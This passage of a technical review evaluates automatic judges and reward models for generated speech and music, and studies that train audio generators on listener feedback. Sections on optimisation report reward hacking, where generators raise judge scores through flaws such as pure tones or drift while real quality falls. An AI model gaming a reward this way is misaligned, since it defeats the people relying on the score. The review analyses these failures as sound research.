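An automatic judge can rank systems very accurately but be much less reliable at choosing between two clips. Kim and colleagues tested TuneJury, their music reward model, on held-out comparisons from AIME, a collection in which crowdworkers compared clips from 12 music generators and a set of real recordings. Each source's average TuneJury score correlated at 0.98 with its win rate, but TuneJury picked the winning clip in only 67% of individual pairs.

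The two results are compatible because averaging over many pairs removes much of the error. Suppose that system A makes the better clip in 60% of pairs, and that a judge identifies the better clip two-thirds of the time, whichever system made it. The judge then picks A in about 53% of pairs (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3). The judge is little help with any single pair, but over 1,000 independent pairs it will put A ahead about 98% of the time.

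A judge can also correlate highly with listeners across systems without being able to tell good clips from bad ones. If it had learned only to recognise each generator's sound, and which generators people like, it would rank the systems correctly, but its choices between two clips from the same generator would be no better than chance. Best-of-N selection, GRPO and DPO pairs such as those Hung and colleagues built for TangoFlux all depend on comparing clips from one model. A developer who wants to train a generator therefore needs a judge that is accurate on pairs from that generator, which a high correlation across systems does not guarantee.

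### Conventional measures

In their 2025 review, Broukhim and colleagues found that conventional metrics match listeners' judgments in some settings but not others. In speech synthesis, WER can improve while naturalness gets worse. PESQ fails on modern neural vocoders, the networks that produce the final waveform in many synthesisers. Similarity in MuLan, a joint embedding of music and text, does not reliably follow human evaluations of generated music. The review covers only 30 studies across all audio tasks, and they do not all use the same metrics, so there is little evidence on any one metric.

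Later tests are larger and help to explain the inconsistency. *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of metrics on 1,000 pairs of synthetic clips for which all annotators had agreed on the more natural clip. Choosing the clip with the lower WER gave an accuracy of 58%. WER cannot distinguish between two clips that a recogniser transcribes perfectly, because both have a WER of zero.

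The clip with the higher voice similarity (SIM) was the more natural one in 44.5% of the 1,000 pairs, which is too far below 50% to be chance. A possible explanation is that the reference recordings included whispers, accents and video-game characters, and a faithful copy of an unusual voice may sound less natural than a bland one. The low figure does not count against SIM as a measure of voice similarity, which is all it was meant to capture.

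WER did much better in a dialogue test in *UniSRM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where it picked the preferred reply 84% of the time, compared with 82% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The researchers had created many of the poor replies by changing the words, the speaker or the emotion, and a speech recogniser easily detects wrong words. WER's agreement with listeners therefore depends on how often the clips in a test differ in their words.

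How well audio-text similarity scores agree with human listeners depends on both the network that computes them and the test. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared a general version of CLAP with one specialised for music, and each did better on one of two tests. The general version correlated better with listeners' ratings of how well 500 clips matched their descriptions (0.45 against 0.29), but the specialised version was more accurate on 250 pairs from the researchers' own collection (70% against 62%).

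### Reward models for speech

Zhang and colleagues also collected one of the largest sets of human preferences for synthetic speech. Over two months, 69 annotators compared 99,000 pairs from six synthesisers, in Chinese, English and a mixture of the two. Two people judged each pair on a five-point comparative scale, and a third joined if they disagreed. Zhang and colleagues estimated the market value of this work at about 70,000 US dollars. Annotators were unanimous on 51.5% of pairs, and agreement was lower for expressive speech than for regular speech.

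They used the labels to train a generative reward model, which writes an analysis of two clips before it scores them. They first trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open audio-language model, to imitate analyses by Gemini-2.5-Flash. Then they applied GRPO to pairs that Gemini had judged wrongly, with a reward for matching the human label. The resulting model matched the human label on 77.2% of the 1,000 test pairs, and on 79.4% when it drew on ten sampled answers. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which outputs only a score, reached 72.7% after training on the same data. All these figures would probably be lower on typical pairs, since the test contained only pairs with full agreement and no ties.

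Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Preferences*, found the opposite order. They built MOS-RMBench by converting ratings from existing listening tests into pairs, with the higher-MOS clip as the chosen one. They trained several kinds of reward model, all starting from Qwen2-Audio, on 55,333 of these pairs. A Bradley-Terry model that output only a score was the most accurate overall, at 80.0%, while the best generative model in the main comparison reached 77.6%. The ratings covered noisy calls, enhanced speech and singing as well as synthesis, so the two studies tested somewhat different things. Together they give no general reason to expect a judge that writes explanations to be more accurate.

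Automatic judges' explanations can mislead. *SpeechCritic* reports that judges sometimes give persuasive reasons for wrong verdicts. It also cites an audit in which judges relied too much on shortcuts such as loudness and emotional delivery, and rarely mentioned them in their reasons.

On MOS-RMBench, UTMOS, a widely used network that predicts MOS, was much less accurate on unfamiliar material. It chose correctly on 86.7% of pairs from BVCC, a collection of synthetic and natural English speech that it was trained on, but on only 60.8% of pairs from the VoiceMOS Challenge 2023, which includes synthetic French speech, converted singing and noisy Mandarin speech. The accuracy of Cao and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model fell less, from 85.7% to 77.7%. Its training data was closer to the newer collection because it included singing and noisy Mandarin speech.

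All the models performed poorly when two clips had nearly the same MOS. This is partly because of the labels. The researchers required only that the two averages differ, and a second panel might well reverse an order based on averages of 3.50 and 3.52. Adding a reward based on the size of the MOS gap improved a generative model by more than three points on the closest pairs. Cao and colleagues also randomly swapped the order of the clips during testing. This stops a bias towards one position from inflating the accuracy, but it does not measure how many verdicts would change if each pair were reversed.

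Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *M5-TTS*, tested whether the order of the clips affected the verdicts of their reward model, VoiceJudge. The model combines a pretrained speech network with a small scoring module, and they trained it on about 100,000 pairs labelled by people. They used it to compare the naturalness of their own compact synthesiser, M5-TTS, with that of a rival on 311 sentences. M5-TTS won 84.9% of comparisons in one order and 86.5% in the other. The two runs agreed on the winner for 92.6% of sentences, so about 23 verdicts changed, although the overall result barely moved. This consistency is necessary but does not establish accuracy, since a judge that always picked the louder clip would give the same verdict in both orders.

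GSRM, the reward model of Shen and colleagues, rates one dialogue at a time, so clip order cannot affect its ratings. It was trained on about 31,000 expert ratings of synthetic dialogues. Software measured the pitch, loudness and duration of each vowel in these dialogues, and GPT-4o wrote an explanation connecting the measurements with the human ratings. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to produce the measurements, explanation and ratings from the audio alone. Because GPT-4o could see the ratings when it wrote the explanations, they are plausible justifications that may not describe what the listeners noticed.

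Shen and colleagues tested GSRM on an unfamiliar system using 490 dialogues from a different, full-duplex speech model. Simpler methods correlated poorly with the average human rating on these dialogues. GSRM's base model, trained to output ratings without an explanation, reached a correlation of 0.252, and Gemini-2.5-Pro with five rated examples reached 0.140. Gemini did slightly better, at 0.193, when it received only a written description of the acoustic measurements, which suggests that it has trouble extracting such details from sound.

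According to Shen and colleagues, GSRM does much better than existing predictors and approaches the consistency of human raters. They measure that consistency by the correlation between two halves of the panel, again about 0.53 on these dialogues, and treat it as an upper bound. The true upper bound is considerably higher, because each half-panel is noisy, whereas a judge is compared with the steadier average of the whole panel. That average has a reliability of about 0.69, so a judge that predicted listeners' shared opinion perfectly would correlate with it at about 0.83, the square root of 0.69. A judge that only approaches 0.53 is therefore well short of the upper bound.

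UniSRM relies much less on human labels. Wang and colleagues had Gemini models score synthetic clips on several qualities, such as fidelity to the text and expressiveness, and trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to imitate the scores and explanations. They then trained it further using GRPO, with one reward for the correct verdict and another for ranking the two clips correctly on each quality. People checked the GRPO data and the test set, and the researchers kept only examples on which Gemini's label matched the human majority. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes every pair on which the majority disagreed with Gemini, so the test set cannot be used to check whether UniSRM has inherited Gemini's mistakes on those pairs.

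The table compares accuracies on the two studies' tests of paired clips.

| Judge | Source of its training labels | Zhang and colleagues' test | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | None for this task | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| UTMOS | Human ratings | 53.7% | 50.2% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B, prompted | None for this task | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted | None for this task | 69.1% | 60.4% |
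| SpeechJudge | 99,000 human-labelled pairs, filtered for training | 77.2% | 57.2% |
| UniSRM | Gemini, partly checked by people | Not tested | 65.1% |

SpeechJudge's accuracy is 20 points lower on the second test, slightly below that of WER. This is partly because it was trained to judge naturalness, while Wang and colleagues' labels also reflect speaker similarity and fidelity to the text, and their pairs include real recordings. Even so, a developer who knew only the 77.2% would have expected far better results on what looks like the same task. Each reward model has the highest accuracy on the test that its own developers built.

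*SpeechCritic* takes a third approach, using a small number of human labels to correct an automatic labeller. The researchers used 315 labelled comparisons to find acoustic measurements that predict listeners' choices about the speaker's voice, emotion, timing and pronunciation. They converted these measurements into probabilities, which they gave to Gemini-3.1-Pro as hints while it labelled more than 10,000 further comparisons. The hints improved agreement with people on the separate qualities by 6.3 points but had no detectable effect on the choice of overall winner, where Gemini was right about 70% of the time. A member of the human panel matched the panel's majority 85.8% of the time, but this figure is inflated because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

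A larger problem was that Gemini marked too few ties. Listeners marked 55% of their comparisons on individual qualities as ties, while Gemini without the hints marked only 20%. Preference pairs labelled this way would contain many differences that people do not hear.

### Reward models for music

Music Arena is a public website where visitors request a piece of music, hear clips from two generators, and then vote for one, declare a tie or reject both. New generators appear on the site soon after release. Ma and colleagues started with 2,800 comparisons logged up to December 2025. They removed failed generations, ties and cases where the visitor rejected both clips, which left 1,340 pairs.

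A single visitor's vote on Music Arena is a noisy label. Two of the TuneJury researchers judged 30 pairs without seeing the visitors' votes. They agreed with those votes on 19 and 21 pairs respectively, and with each other on 26. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that accuracy around 70% on Music Arena may be near the highest a judge can attain.

TuneJury is deliberately simple. It converts the audio and text prompt into vectors using networks that stay frozen during training. A music version of CLAP produces 512 numbers for the audio and 512 for the prompt, and MERT, a network pretrained on music, produces another 1,024 for the audio. A small network with about 2.8 million trainable parameters then turns these 2,048 numbers into one score. Kim and colleagues trained it in minutes on one graphics processor, using the Bradley-Terry loss with a target probability of 0.5 for ties.

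TuneJury was trained on 17,554 pairs from four sources, and 12,480 of them came from AIME. The rest came from Music Arena, MusicPrefs (comparisons by crowdworkers) and SongEval, in which professional musicians rated songs on five aesthetic qualities. TuneJury's accuracy was 70.9% on 2,035 held-out pairs without ties. It falls to about 68% without the SongEval pairs, which have a minimum rating gap and are easier.

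Accuracy rises with the difference between the two scores, as these five of the ten groups in the calibration test illustrate.

| Difference between the two scores | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | 52% | 46% |
| 0.40 to 0.56 | 62% | 66% |
| 0.95 to 1.22 | 75% | 77% |
| 1.67 to 2.64 | 88% | 81% |
| Above 2.64 | 97% | 97% |

The expected calibration error is 0.034, so the predictions are about three percentage points off on average. A developer who uses TuneJury to build preference pairs could discard those with a small difference, because it does no better than guessing on them. The last row is less impressive than it looks because SongEval supplies most of the pairs with the largest differences.

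The prompt has little influence on TuneJury's scores. A text-only version was right 51.5% of the time, and audio-only versions came within about a point of the full model. On PAM, a separate set of 500 rated clips, TuneJury's scores correlated at 0.61 with ratings of musical quality but only 0.25 with ratings of how well the clip matched its description, so a polished clip in the wrong genre could score well.

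Ma and colleagues' reward model, CMI-RM, gives separate scores for musical quality and for how well the music matches the instructions, which can include lyrics and a reference recording as well as text. It also adds a trainable part to frozen encoders, but a larger one, with about 30 million parameters. The researchers trained it first on 110,000 pairs labelled by Qwen3-Omni, an open audio-language model, and then on 6,647 human judgments. Most of these judgments came from CMI-Pref, a collection of comparisons by 31 expert annotators.

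After the first stage of training, CMI-RM chose the musically better clip in 70.8% of CMI-Pref test pairs, compared with 60.4% for the labeller that supplied its training labels. Ma and colleagues had removed about 20,000 inconsistent labels and softened the rest, which may have kept the model from copying individual mistakes. Training on human judgments then raised its accuracy to 78.2%. Annotators who judged the test pairs again agreed with the original labels 75.2% of the time. A model can exceed that figure without judging music more accurately than the annotators, because it was trained on choices by the same group that labelled the test.

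Audiobox-Aesthetics and the SongEval reward model learned from individual ratings instead of comparisons. Audiobox-Aesthetics, from Meta, gives speech, music and other sounds four scores, for production quality, production complexity, enjoyment and usefulness. On AIME, the complexity score was right 50% of the time, which is unsurprising because a complex arrangement can be good or bad, and the other three were right 60% to 62% of the time. The next table uses the results Kim and colleagues report for all four judges on three test sets.

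| Judge | Correlation with PAM quality ratings | Accuracy on CMI-Pref | Accuracy on Music Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobox-Aesthetics | 0.54 | 71.6% | 67.4% |
| SongEval reward model | 0.70 | 72.4% | 73.9% |
| CMI-RM | 0.66 | 78.2% (trained on the same collection) | 73.4% |
| TuneJury | 0.61 | 71.4% | 71.9% |

On Music Arena, the top three judges are within two points of each other, and much of that gap could be due to chance. The SongEval model's strong results also suggest that a judge doesn't always need to learn from comparisons. The choice of frozen encoder seems to matter at least as much as the type of label. When Kim and colleagues replaced their encoders with MuQ-MuLan, which CMI-RM uses, and kept the training data the same, accuracy on CMI-Pref rose from 73.8% to 76.8%.

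### Judging new generators

Because Music Arena keeps adding new systems, Kim and colleagues could test TuneJury on music from after its training period. On 799 decisive votes from February and March 2026, TuneJury was 53.7% accurate and CMI-RM was 56.1% accurate. Four of the eleven generators were new to TuneJury. It overrated one of them, ACE-Step Turbo Continuous, picking that system's clip in 74% of the pairs where the voter had preferred the other clip. Part of the decline came from harder comparisons. In April, voters called a tie or rejected both clips in 35% of comparisons, which suggests that many of the newer clips were hard to tell apart.

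To correct for over- and underrated systems, Kim and colleagues subtract an offset b from every score that a given generator receives:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ( (r_1 − b_1) − (r_2 − b_2) )

Here r_1 and r_2 are the unchanged TuneJury scores, and b_1 and b_2 are the offsets of the systems that made the clips. The offset of one familiar system is fixed at zero, and the others are fitted to a few new votes. On a subset of the February and March pairs, 30 votes raised accuracy from about 55% to 58%, and 100 votes raised it to about 60%. Retraining the scoring network with 250 new votes reached only 57%.

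The offsets did not carry over to the following month. TuneJury's accuracy on April's votes was 64% without correction, and offsets based on 30 earlier votes lowered it to 61%. The correction also cannot change which of two clips scores higher if the same generator made both, because b_1 and b_2 are then equal and cancel. It can therefore correct a ranking of systems, but it does not help a developer who wants to select or train on the outputs of a single new generator.

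### From selecting clips to optimising for the score

Selecting the best of several clips is the easiest use of a judge, and it can work even with a mediocre one. Suppose that scores and true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. On average, the best-scoring of 32 clips will score about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and its true quality will be about one standard deviation above the mean, which is still a substantial improvement.

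Ma and colleagues had listeners judge music clips selected by CMI-RM. Two generators each produced ten clips for each of 2,183 prompts, and CMI-RM picked the best of three or the best of ten. Selection improved the output of both generators, but for Stable Audio Open Small, listeners showed little preference between the best of three and the best of ten. Listeners preferred real recordings to the selected clips from either generator.

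Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with TuneJury on four generators, using other metrics in place of listeners. As they increased the number of candidates from 1 to 32, the TuneJury score rose every time, as expected. The CLAP score also ended higher, but the Fréchet audio distance results conflicted. For the 1.5-billion-parameter MusicGen, the selected clips moved closer to real music when measured with CLAP embeddings but further away with MERT embeddings.

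Optimisation is a harder test of an automatic judge because it produces clips that the generator would rarely or never have made otherwise. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues adjusted the random noise from which a generator starts. They generated a clip, scored it with TuneJury, calculated how to change the noise to raise the score, and repeated this five times. In another, they generated 900 clips with FluxAudio-S, a small flow model, and fine-tuned it on the 90 with the highest scores. The table also includes MAUVE audio divergence (MAD), which measures how far a set of clips is from a reference collection of real music. Lower values mean the clips are closer to the collection.

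| Method and generator | TuneJury score | MAD | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted noise, TangoFlux | −0.98 to 0.58 | 4.26 to 2.05 | 0.150 to 0.193 |
| Adjusted noise, Stable Audio Open Small | 0.16 to 0.40 | 1.07 to 1.57 | 0.196 to 0.189 |
| Fine-tuning, FluxAudio-S, lowest learning rate | −0.26 to −0.10 | 1.76 to 2.05 | 0.092 to 0.111 |
| Fine-tuning, FluxAudio-S, highest learning rate | −0.26 to 0.15 | 1.76 to 2.43 | 0.092 to 0.116 |

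TangoFlux improved on all three measures, but it had a lot of room for improvement. It ran with 8 steps here, compared with 50 in its developers' main tests, so some of the gain may come from correcting flaws caused by using fewer steps. Stable Audio Open Small started from a better score. Its TuneJury score rose while both other measures worsened, although the change in CLAP was tiny and the test had only 30 prompts. Fine-tuning FluxAudio-S raised the TuneJury and CLAP scores but moved the music away from the reference collection, with the largest shift at the highest learning rate. When the researchers repeated the procedure at the lowest rate, even the TuneJury score fell, and after three rounds it was below its starting value.

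Kim and colleagues argue that this pattern is evidence of a genuine preference signal because random noise would not produce it, but a score that tracked loudness or a favourite instrument could also rise steadily while the music became less like the reference collection. A higher MAD also does not prove that the music became worse, since listeners might like music that differs from the reference tracks. Only a listening test on the optimised clips could settle the matter, and these experiments did not include one.

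The researchers found two errors when they tested TuneJury on artificial sounds and shortened clips. TuneJury gives white noise very low scores, and it lowers the score of real music steadily as noise increases. But it gave a pure tone at 1,760 hertz a score of −0.07, above the average of −0.18 for 20 clips of real music. When the researchers cut eight pieces of music from ten seconds to one, the average score fell from −0.10 to −0.75. Neither error matters when every candidate is a ten-second piece of music, but during training, a generator that can vary the length of its output, or drift towards sustained tones, could gain reward from either one.

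High accuracy on existing clips therefore justifies using a judge to rank similar clips, preferably after a check on pairs from the same generator. It does not by itself justify using the judge as a training reward, because training changes the clips that the judge has to score. A developer who trains a model this way needs to run new listening tests on its output and repeat them as training continues.

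## Training on choices made by listeners

In early 2024, a team at Google DeepMind trained a music generator on choices made by its users. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first music generation system fine-tuned from human feedback. Newer generators have since replaced the starting model, but the experiment is still useful because the team trained the same model on automatic rewards, on user preferences, and on both in sequence, then had people compare the results.

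### 300,000 choices from a public demo

The starting model was MusicLM, a language model that turns a text description into audio tokens. Google offered it to the public through the demo site AI Test Kitchen. A user typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips, and could award a trophy to the better one. Cideron and colleagues report that the site deliberately gave no criteria, because the researchers wanted to learn users' overall taste. However, *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, a later review by Herremans and Roy (2025), says that users judged quality, musical coherence and fit to the text.

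The researchers kept only choices from users who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 preference pairs. They argue that these users are better judges than paid raters for this purpose, because users want the music they asked for, while raters follow instructions and often live in countries where the product isn't available. However, users didn't have to award a trophy, so the data probably over-represent pairs with an obvious winner and users who like giving feedback. Outside researchers can't check this because the data remain proprietary, as Herremans and Roy note, whereas the votes from Music Arena are public.

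The team trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on 285,000 of the pairs and kept 15,000 for testing. The model takes the prompt and a clip's audio tokens as input. The team initialized it with MusicLM's weights because a reward model trained from scratch did no better than chance. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 pairs each, slightly more than one pass through the data.

The finished reward model picked the user's favourite in 60% of test pairs. As a benchmark, members of the team judged 156 of the comparisons themselves and also matched the users 60% of the time. With so few comparisons, their true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 68%. People agree more about text, with Cideron and colleagues citing 73% to 77% agreement for a well-known set of preferences between written summaries.

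### Three ways of training one generator

Reinforcement learning needed prompts but no recordings. The researchers used the 300,000 prompts that users had typed, captions from an existing music dataset, and about four million sentences that a language model had written about popular songs. For each prompt, the policy generated a 30-second clip and received a score for it. The team then applied REINFORCE with a KL penalty, which in simplified form maximises

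(1 − α) · Σ log π(a_t | s_t) · (R_t − V(s_t)) − α · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here a_t is the audio token at position t, s_t is everything before it, and R_t is the reward still to come. The baseline V is a second network's estimate of that reward. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reward.

MusicRL-R, the first of the three trained models, used two automatic rewards. One was the MuLan score, which measures how well a clip matches its prompt. The other came from a network that predicts people's ratings of acoustic quality, and its training data included three human ratings for every clip. MusicRL-R therefore also learned from listeners, though their ratings covered only acoustic quality. MusicRL-U used only the user-preference reward. MusicRL-RU started from the finished MusicRL-R and continued training with the user-preference reward.

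| Model | Training steps | Win rate over MusicLM | Mean score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM (base) | None | | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-R (automatic rewards) | 10,000 | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U (user preferences) | 2,000 | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU (both in sequence) | 10,000 + 1,000 | 87% | 3.82 |

These results come from raters with more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles. For each pair of models, three raters scored both clips for each of 101 prompts, giving 303 comparisons. The win rates leave out ties. Counting ties, MusicRL-R won 65% of its comparisons with the base model, tied 22% and lost 13%. MusicRL-RU also beat MusicRL-R in 66% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and MusicRL-U in 62%.

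A reward model that is wrong on 40% of pairs still produced a clear improvement. This is possible because reinforcement learning averages over many thousands of clips, so errors in different directions largely cancel.

The comparison between MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U is harder to interpret. Raters were told to consider fit to the prompt, acoustic quality and overall appeal, and MusicRL-R had been trained on the first two. The users whose preferences trained MusicRL-U had no such instructions. The test therefore probably favoured MusicRL-R, and the equal mean scores may understate what the user preferences contributed.

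The 66% win rate of MusicRL-RU over MusicRL-R is the best evidence that training on users' choices helped. MusicRL-RU was trained for 1,000 more steps, but the team had run MusicRL-R for 20,000 steps and judged the 10,000-step version best. More training on the automatic rewards would therefore probably not have produced the same gain.

Cideron and colleagues acknowledge that the people who gave the feedback differed from those who evaluated the result. Experienced raters liked the music better after the model was trained on users' choices, but the team did not test whether the users would too, which it could have done by putting the new model into the same demo. The users had also compared clips from a different version of MusicLM, so the reward model had to score music from a generator whose output it had not been trained on.

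### What the users were judging

Cideron and colleagues tried to work out what drove users' choices by testing simpler predictors on the 15,000 held-out pairs. Users preferred the clip with the higher MuLan score in 51.6% of pairs, and the clip with the higher predicted quality in 53.3%. Removing the prompt from the reward model's input did not significantly change its accuracy, but limiting the audio to three to five seconds reduced accuracy from 60% to about 56%. They conclude that fit to the prompt and audio quality explain only part of users' preferences, and that much of the rest is "musicality", or general pleasantness.

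The two low percentages only weakly support this conclusion, because both predictors are imperfect. Suppose users cared only about fit to the prompt and picked the better-fitting clip 65% of the time, and MuLan could identify that clip 60% of the time. MuLan would then match 53% of choices (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35), so fit would seem almost irrelevant even though it was all users cared about. MuLan may well do poorly here, since both clips came from the same generator and prompt and probably differed little in fit.

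Removing the prompt is a better test of whether its fit with the audio mattered, since a reward model that had relied on the prompt should have become less accurate. Even so, the result could mean either that users ignored the prompt or that the reward model never learned to compare it with the audio.

The argument from shorter excerpts assumes that audio quality stays constant through a clip, so that a few seconds are enough to judge it. A burst of distortion in the fifteenth second would break that assumption. The drop is also limited, since a reward model given three to five seconds of audio still keeps about six of its ten points above chance. Melody and structure can hardly develop in that time, but instruments, genre, voices and sound quality are all audible. The remainder after subtracting two rough proxies therefore includes a mixture of things, among them personal taste and any acoustic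 flaws that the quality network missed. It would have been more direct to ask a sample of users why they gave the trophy.

### When the reward stops tracking preference

During training on user preferences, the average reward score rose from −1.5 to over 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 3-point increase means that a user should prefer the new music about 95% of the time. When raters had a preference, they chose the new music 74% of the time. The raters came from a different population than the users, and the team may have evaluated a version with a somewhat lower score, but the large difference between 95% and 74% suggests that part of the rise was reward hacking.

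Other measurements support this. Training on the user-preference reward stopped helping in under 2,000 steps, whereas the automatic rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise. When training on user preferences went on too long, the MuLan score dropped sharply, which means the music no longer matched the prompts. In the version the team selected, the MuLan score had fallen only from 0.58 to 0.55, while predicted acoustic quality had risen from 3.5 to 4.0.

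The automatic rewards had the same weakness. Training on acoustic quality alone raised the predicted quality from 3.5 to 4.6, but the user-preference model's scores began to fall after 10,000 steps. Combining quality with MuLan was more stable and raised both scores. These findings explain the order of training in MusicRL-RU, which ended with a short stage on user preferences. Cideron and colleagues found that this worked better than optimising all three rewards at once. They chose when to stop partly by listening to the output, which helped catch problems that the KL penalty did not prevent.

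### Yes-or-no labels for sound effects

A text-to-audio model that receives the prompt "a dog barks, then a door slams" may leave out the door or put it first. In *BATON*, Liao, Han and colleagues (2024) used human labels to reduce both errors in TANGO, a diffusion model. They had GPT-4 write 962 prompts that combine two or three common sounds, and TANGO generated five clips for each. Annotators, who could skip unclear cases, labelled 2,763 of the 4,810 clips as matching the prompt or not. For prompts with two sounds, they judged whether both were present, and 56% of the clips passed. For prompts with three, they judged the order, and 38% passed.

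Each label applies to a single clip, so the labels are not preference pairs. Liao and colleagues chose them because whether a sound is missing is a matter of fact, and they recommend richer feedback for subjective qualities such as emotional expression. They trained a reward model on the labels, using CLAP's text and audio encoders followed by a small network that outputs a score between 0 and 1. They then used the model to score the clips that people had not labelled.

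They then fine-tuned TANGO with a weighted version of its ordinary training loss:

loss = average of r · ‖ε − ε_θ‖² over generated clips + β · average of ‖ε − ε_θ‖² over original training clips

Here ε is the noise added to a clip, ε_θ is the model's prediction of that noise, r is the clip's reward, and β is 0.5. A clip with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a reward of 0.1. A clip with a reward of zero has no influence, so unlike a model trained with DPO, this one learns nothing from its worst clips. The second term keeps the model close to its original training data.

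Forty people rated the results on a five-point scale. Faithfulness to the prompt rose from 3.70 to 4.42 for prompts with two sounds and from 3.83 to 4.41 for prompts with three. Ratings of audio quality rose by about half a point for both kinds of prompt, although the annotators whose choices were used for training had never judged quality.

Liao and colleagues also checked whether extra training alone could explain the gain. On the three-sound prompts, TANGO's CLAP score was 35.9%. Fine-tuning on the same clips without the reward weights raised it to 37.5%, and adding the weights raised it to 41.9%. About a quarter of the improvement therefore came from the extra data and training, and the rest from the weights.

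This is an unusually good control, but part of the gain could be circular because the reward model uses CLAP encoders and the evaluation uses CLAP scores. Replacing the CLAP text encoder with one from a language model still gave 40.9%, which makes circularity less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the audio encoder was still CLAP's. The forty raters did not hear the version trained without weights, so their ratings cannot show whether circularity contributed to the gain.

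The control also doesn't show that people had to supply the weights. *Tango 2* (Majumder, Hung and colleagues, 2024) trained a model from the same family on pairs ranked by CLAP rather than by listeners, and also reports higher ratings from people. A version of BATON weighted by plain CLAP scores would have directly tested how much the 2,763 labels added.

### Speech feedback without pairs

Zero-shot speech synthesisers imitate a voice from a few seconds of recording. In *Enhancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Human Feedback*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that preference pairs suit these models badly because a synthesiser given the same text and voice sample tends to produce near-identical readings, which listeners struggle to choose between. Their method, UNO (uncertainty-aware optimisation), therefore generates each sentence with several voice samples. It needs only a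 label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each clip and a measure u of how uncertain that label is.

For a clip y and its input x, let R = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the same log-ratio that appears in DPO. The loss is

1 − σ(R/u − z) for a desirable clip, and 1 − σ(z − R/u) for an undesirable one

where z is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. In DPO, the rejected clip provides the point of comparison. Here z does, so a desirable clip lowers the loss only if its probability rises by more than the policy's general drift. A small u makes R count for more, so the model learns faster from labels on which people agree.

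Chen and colleagues got most of their labels from two networks they had trained to imitate human ratings, rather than directly from listeners. The training data was a public collection of over 20,000 synthetic clips with at least 17 ratings each. The networks labelled 200 clips as desirable and 200 as undesirable. In a separate run, three listeners labelled clips in batches of four. They were asked to choose two good and two bad clips from each batch, and the majority decided. Chen and colleagues assigned an uncertainty of 0.1 to unanimous labels and 0.5 to split ones.

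The base synthesiser, VoiceCraft, had a MOS of 3.38. Training on simulated labels raised it to 4.06, and training on the three listeners' labels raised it to 3.98. Real recordings scored 4.55. The scores of the two trained models aren't directly comparable, because ten listeners rated the model trained on simulated labels, while the three who had supplied the human labels rated the model trained on them. The 3.98 therefore measures how well the model learned these three people's preferences, and a new panel might have given it a different score.

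Much of the gain seems to come from removing outright failures. VoiceCraft sometimes repeated words or broke off, and its WER fell from 8.4% to 2.6% with simulated labels. Listeners reported that these faults had disappeared. A larger version started with a WER of only 2.7%, and its network-predicted MOS rose by just 0.11, from 4.30 to 4.41, compared with 0.66 for the smaller model. A speech recogniser can also detect repeated and missing words, so this experiment provides little evidence on whether listeners' labels help with qualities that only people can judge.

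### Small batches of new labels

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, studied rhythm and intonation in a Korean synthesiser for call-centre speech. They collected 200 new preference pairs in each of three rounds. After each round they trained the model with DPO, then used the updated model to generate the next clips and as the new reference model. For comparison, they trained the same base model with GRPO on an automatic reward that combined transcription accuracy with the likelihood of the output.

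In a blind test, 27 people cast 596 votes on which of two clips sounded more natural in pitch and flow. The researchers converted the votes to scores using Elo, a chess rating system in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of games.

| Model | Character error rate | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.9% | 1,150 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.8% | 1,097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.6% | 1,190 |
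| DPO, round 3 | 3.3% | 1,064 |
| GRPO on automatic reward | 2.2% | 754 |

The GRPO model made the fewest transcription errors but sounded monotonous, and its Elo score implies that listeners would prefer the base model about nine times in ten. This is strong evidence that the automatic reward damaged the speech. The evidence that human labels improved it is much weaker. Two of the three DPO rounds scored below the base model, including the first, which Shin and colleagues describe as a rise because it scored above GRPO. The second round led the base model by 40 points, an expected win rate of about 56%, but each of the nine systems took part in only roughly 130 votes, too few to distinguish 56% from 50%. Picking the best of three rounds also makes a lucky result more likely.

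The experiment therefore supports only the narrower claim that training on 600 human pairs did far less harm than training on the automatic reward. It does not show whether the source of the labels or the training method made the difference, because the GRPO model trained on 1.6 million prompts and had much more opportunity to drift.

### Reusing choices through a reward model

Developers can also reuse listeners' choices by fitting a reward model to them once and applying it to other generators. Both Zhang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues built speech reward models for this purpose. Some of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues collected compare clips from the same synthesiser, as training requires. Shen and colleagues report that using their model as the reward in RLHF made a speech system sound more natural.

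The TuneJury team tried this for music in a competition entry, *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 120-million-parameter flow model using a version of TuneJury trained on about 22,000 public pairs. They first gave the flow model each training clip's TuneJury score as an extra input, so it could learn what high-scoring music sounds like. They then generated about 630 clips, kept the 64 best according to an equal mix of TuneJury and CLAP scores, and continued training with those clips added to the original data.

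| Stage | Fréchet audio distance | CLAP score | TuneJury score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with scores as input | 0.468 | 0.262 | 0.03 |
| After training on the selected clips | 0.432 | 0.290 | 0.52 |

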